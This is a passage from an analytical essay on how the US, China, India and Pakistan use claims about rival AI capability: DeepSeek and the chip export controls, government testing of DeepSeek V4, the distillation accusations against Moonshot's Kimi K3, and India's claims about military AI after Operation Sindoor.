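*Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) reported the first measure eleven days before R1's release. The H20 is the harder case. In January, Reuters reported in a story on Arab News that Trump's officials were in early discussions about limiting the chip, an idea they had inherited. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for the same limits and cited DeepSeek.

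Bargaining shaped the US response as much as alarm did. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported on 9 April that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict H20 exports after Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's club and the company promised new American investments. Yet Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that H20 exports would need a licence, reportedly because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers (Radio Free Asia, *US hits China with export restrictions on chips used for DeepSeek*, 2025). Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion. By July, Huang was saying that deliveries would resume under an agreement with the administration (Caixin Global, 2025).

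DeepSeek probably made the H20 limits easier to impose, and may have brought them forward. But the government lifted them about three months later, when China's models were no weaker, so trade policy seems to have mattered more than fear of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's clearest effects were the two measures in the table that nobody seems to have planned before January, both of which were ways of finding out more. Mintz (2025), an American law firm, describes lawmakers giving Nvidia until 30 April to hand over its communications with DeepSeek.

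### Testing a rival's model

A government can test a rival's model directly if it can download it. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model. DeepSeek's technical report had rated V4 about equal to American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

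DeepSeek does not seem to have falsified its scores. CAISI repeated one of the company's tests and got the same result. But the standing of DeepSeek's V4 against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended on the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not choose them afterward to make V4 look bad.

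To combine nine tests into one figure, CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use for school exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

Software then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Tasks that nearly every model solves do little to distinguish the models' abilities, so including many easy tests does little to hide a gap on hard ones. On CAISI's published scale, each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

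People outside Washington may have reason to doubt an American agency's verdict on a Chinese model, because the agency's political leaders have a use for it. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to make a claim about American capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes him as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". "Far behind" was a generous reading of the results, in which the best American model led on almost every test and by more than 20% on programming and hacking tasks.

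The tests look more reliable than the speech. The eight-month lag is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found independently. CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In the first evaluation, an American model did the same work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests.

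Testing can show how well a model performs, but it reveals little about how the developer made it or what else the developer has. Governments rely on intelligence to learn these things, and they seldom publish it. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models, citing information in the government's possession that outsiders cannot verify.

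### Kimi K3 and the uses of a rival's success

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The next day President Xi Jinping opened China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, where Moonshot had a booth. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence. K3 went to the top of one public ranking for designing web pages and apps. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), the South China Morning Post reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". (Alibaba, which had just released a strong model of its own, owns the newspaper.)

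On 23 July, a week after the release and four days before Moonshot posted the weights, British and American government testers reported that the model was well below the leading American ones at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the result to mean a lag of about six months in that field. The testers looked only at hacking, so they did not refute Moonshot's broader comparison, but their results made a gap of only weeks look doubtful.

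American officials had already turned to how Moonshot built K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 by training K3 on its answers to a huge number of questions. Kratsios also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*, though his company sells chips and so has little reason to agree. By the end of July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called distillation theft, and the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, according to McGuire and his interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

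McGuire finds the charge of distillation convincing, partly because K3 often identifies itself as Claude. That alone is weak evidence, as it was with Rio de Janeiro's model. The resemblance he finds between K3's prose and Claude Fable's is somewhat stronger evidence. Kratsios's charge is in effect a rival's claim about K3's origin, and it is politically convenient. If K3 is good because its developers copied an American model using American chips, the United States still leads, and the remedy is tighter control of American models and chips.

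On 22 April a House committee had already approved a bill to list and sanction companies that extract American models in this way, and Kratsios had signed the White House memo on the subject the following day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). O'Brien reported that the crackdown came as China was narrowing the gap, and quoted an analyst who doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi before a visit to Beijing in May.

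In these American examples, officials pointed to what Chinese companies had built and how, so they had little need to cite Chinese ministers' boasts. Americans also cited Chinese progress in support of different policies. Sacks wanted to export more American chips so that Huawei would not fill the market. Warren and Hawley wanted to export fewer, as does McGuire. Huang argued that export controls had failed because they pushed China to develop its own chips. Since people used the same facts to argue for both more and fewer chip exports, at least some of them had probably made up their minds beforehand.

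Chinese officials have mostly responded to American restrictions. After the Huawei warning of May 2025, Beijing accused Washington of undermining a recent trade truce, and its commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measures. Lim (2025) notes in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* that China has put more money into its technology industry since the controls began. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country". No public example stands out of a Chinese official using Lutnick's talk of dominance to seek a bigger budget.

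### Claims about military AI

Claims about military AI should alarm rivals most, because the threat is obvious and outsiders can rarely test the claims. India made several such claims after Operation Sindoor, its name for its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025.

That month the government's Press Information Bureau said that the air force had jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes, "demonstrating India's technological edge". On 6 October Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the fighting, told reporters that AI had combined 26 years of data on Pakistani movements with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites, and had reached 94% accuracy, according to ThePrint and The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025)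 reports that the army had used home-grown software and planned to add a military language model.

The 94% accuracy figure means little without an explanation of what was measured. It might be the share of Pakistani units the system located, the share of its warnings that proved right, or the share of strikes that hit. If the army asked about 1,000 places and 60 of them held Pakistani units, a program that answered "nothing there" every time would be right 940 times and also score 94%. Sahni was describing the work of his own former directorate, and neither the data nor the method is public, so the claim is unsupported so far.

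Pakistan responded to Indian military AI two weeks before Sahni spoke. On 24 September its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time, according to the United Nations record. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports that he asked for a ban on military AI without meaningful human control. Pakistan repeated the complaint in a written statement to the UN later that autumn. Both times it was objecting to weapons that India had fired. No Pakistani reply to the 94% figure seems to be on record, though any serious reply would probably be secret.

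No government appears to have publicly tied a budget or an export control since 2025 to a particular Russian or Chinese statement about military AI. Defence ministries may respond in classified plans, and they have better sources than speeches. American officials explain the chip controls by describing what the Chinese military could do with American hardware. In July 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, opposed resuming sales of the H20 chip to China, arguing that they would strengthen Beijing's armed forces. He said the chip "far surpasses China's indigenous capability", so his case for controls depended on China's own chips being weaker.
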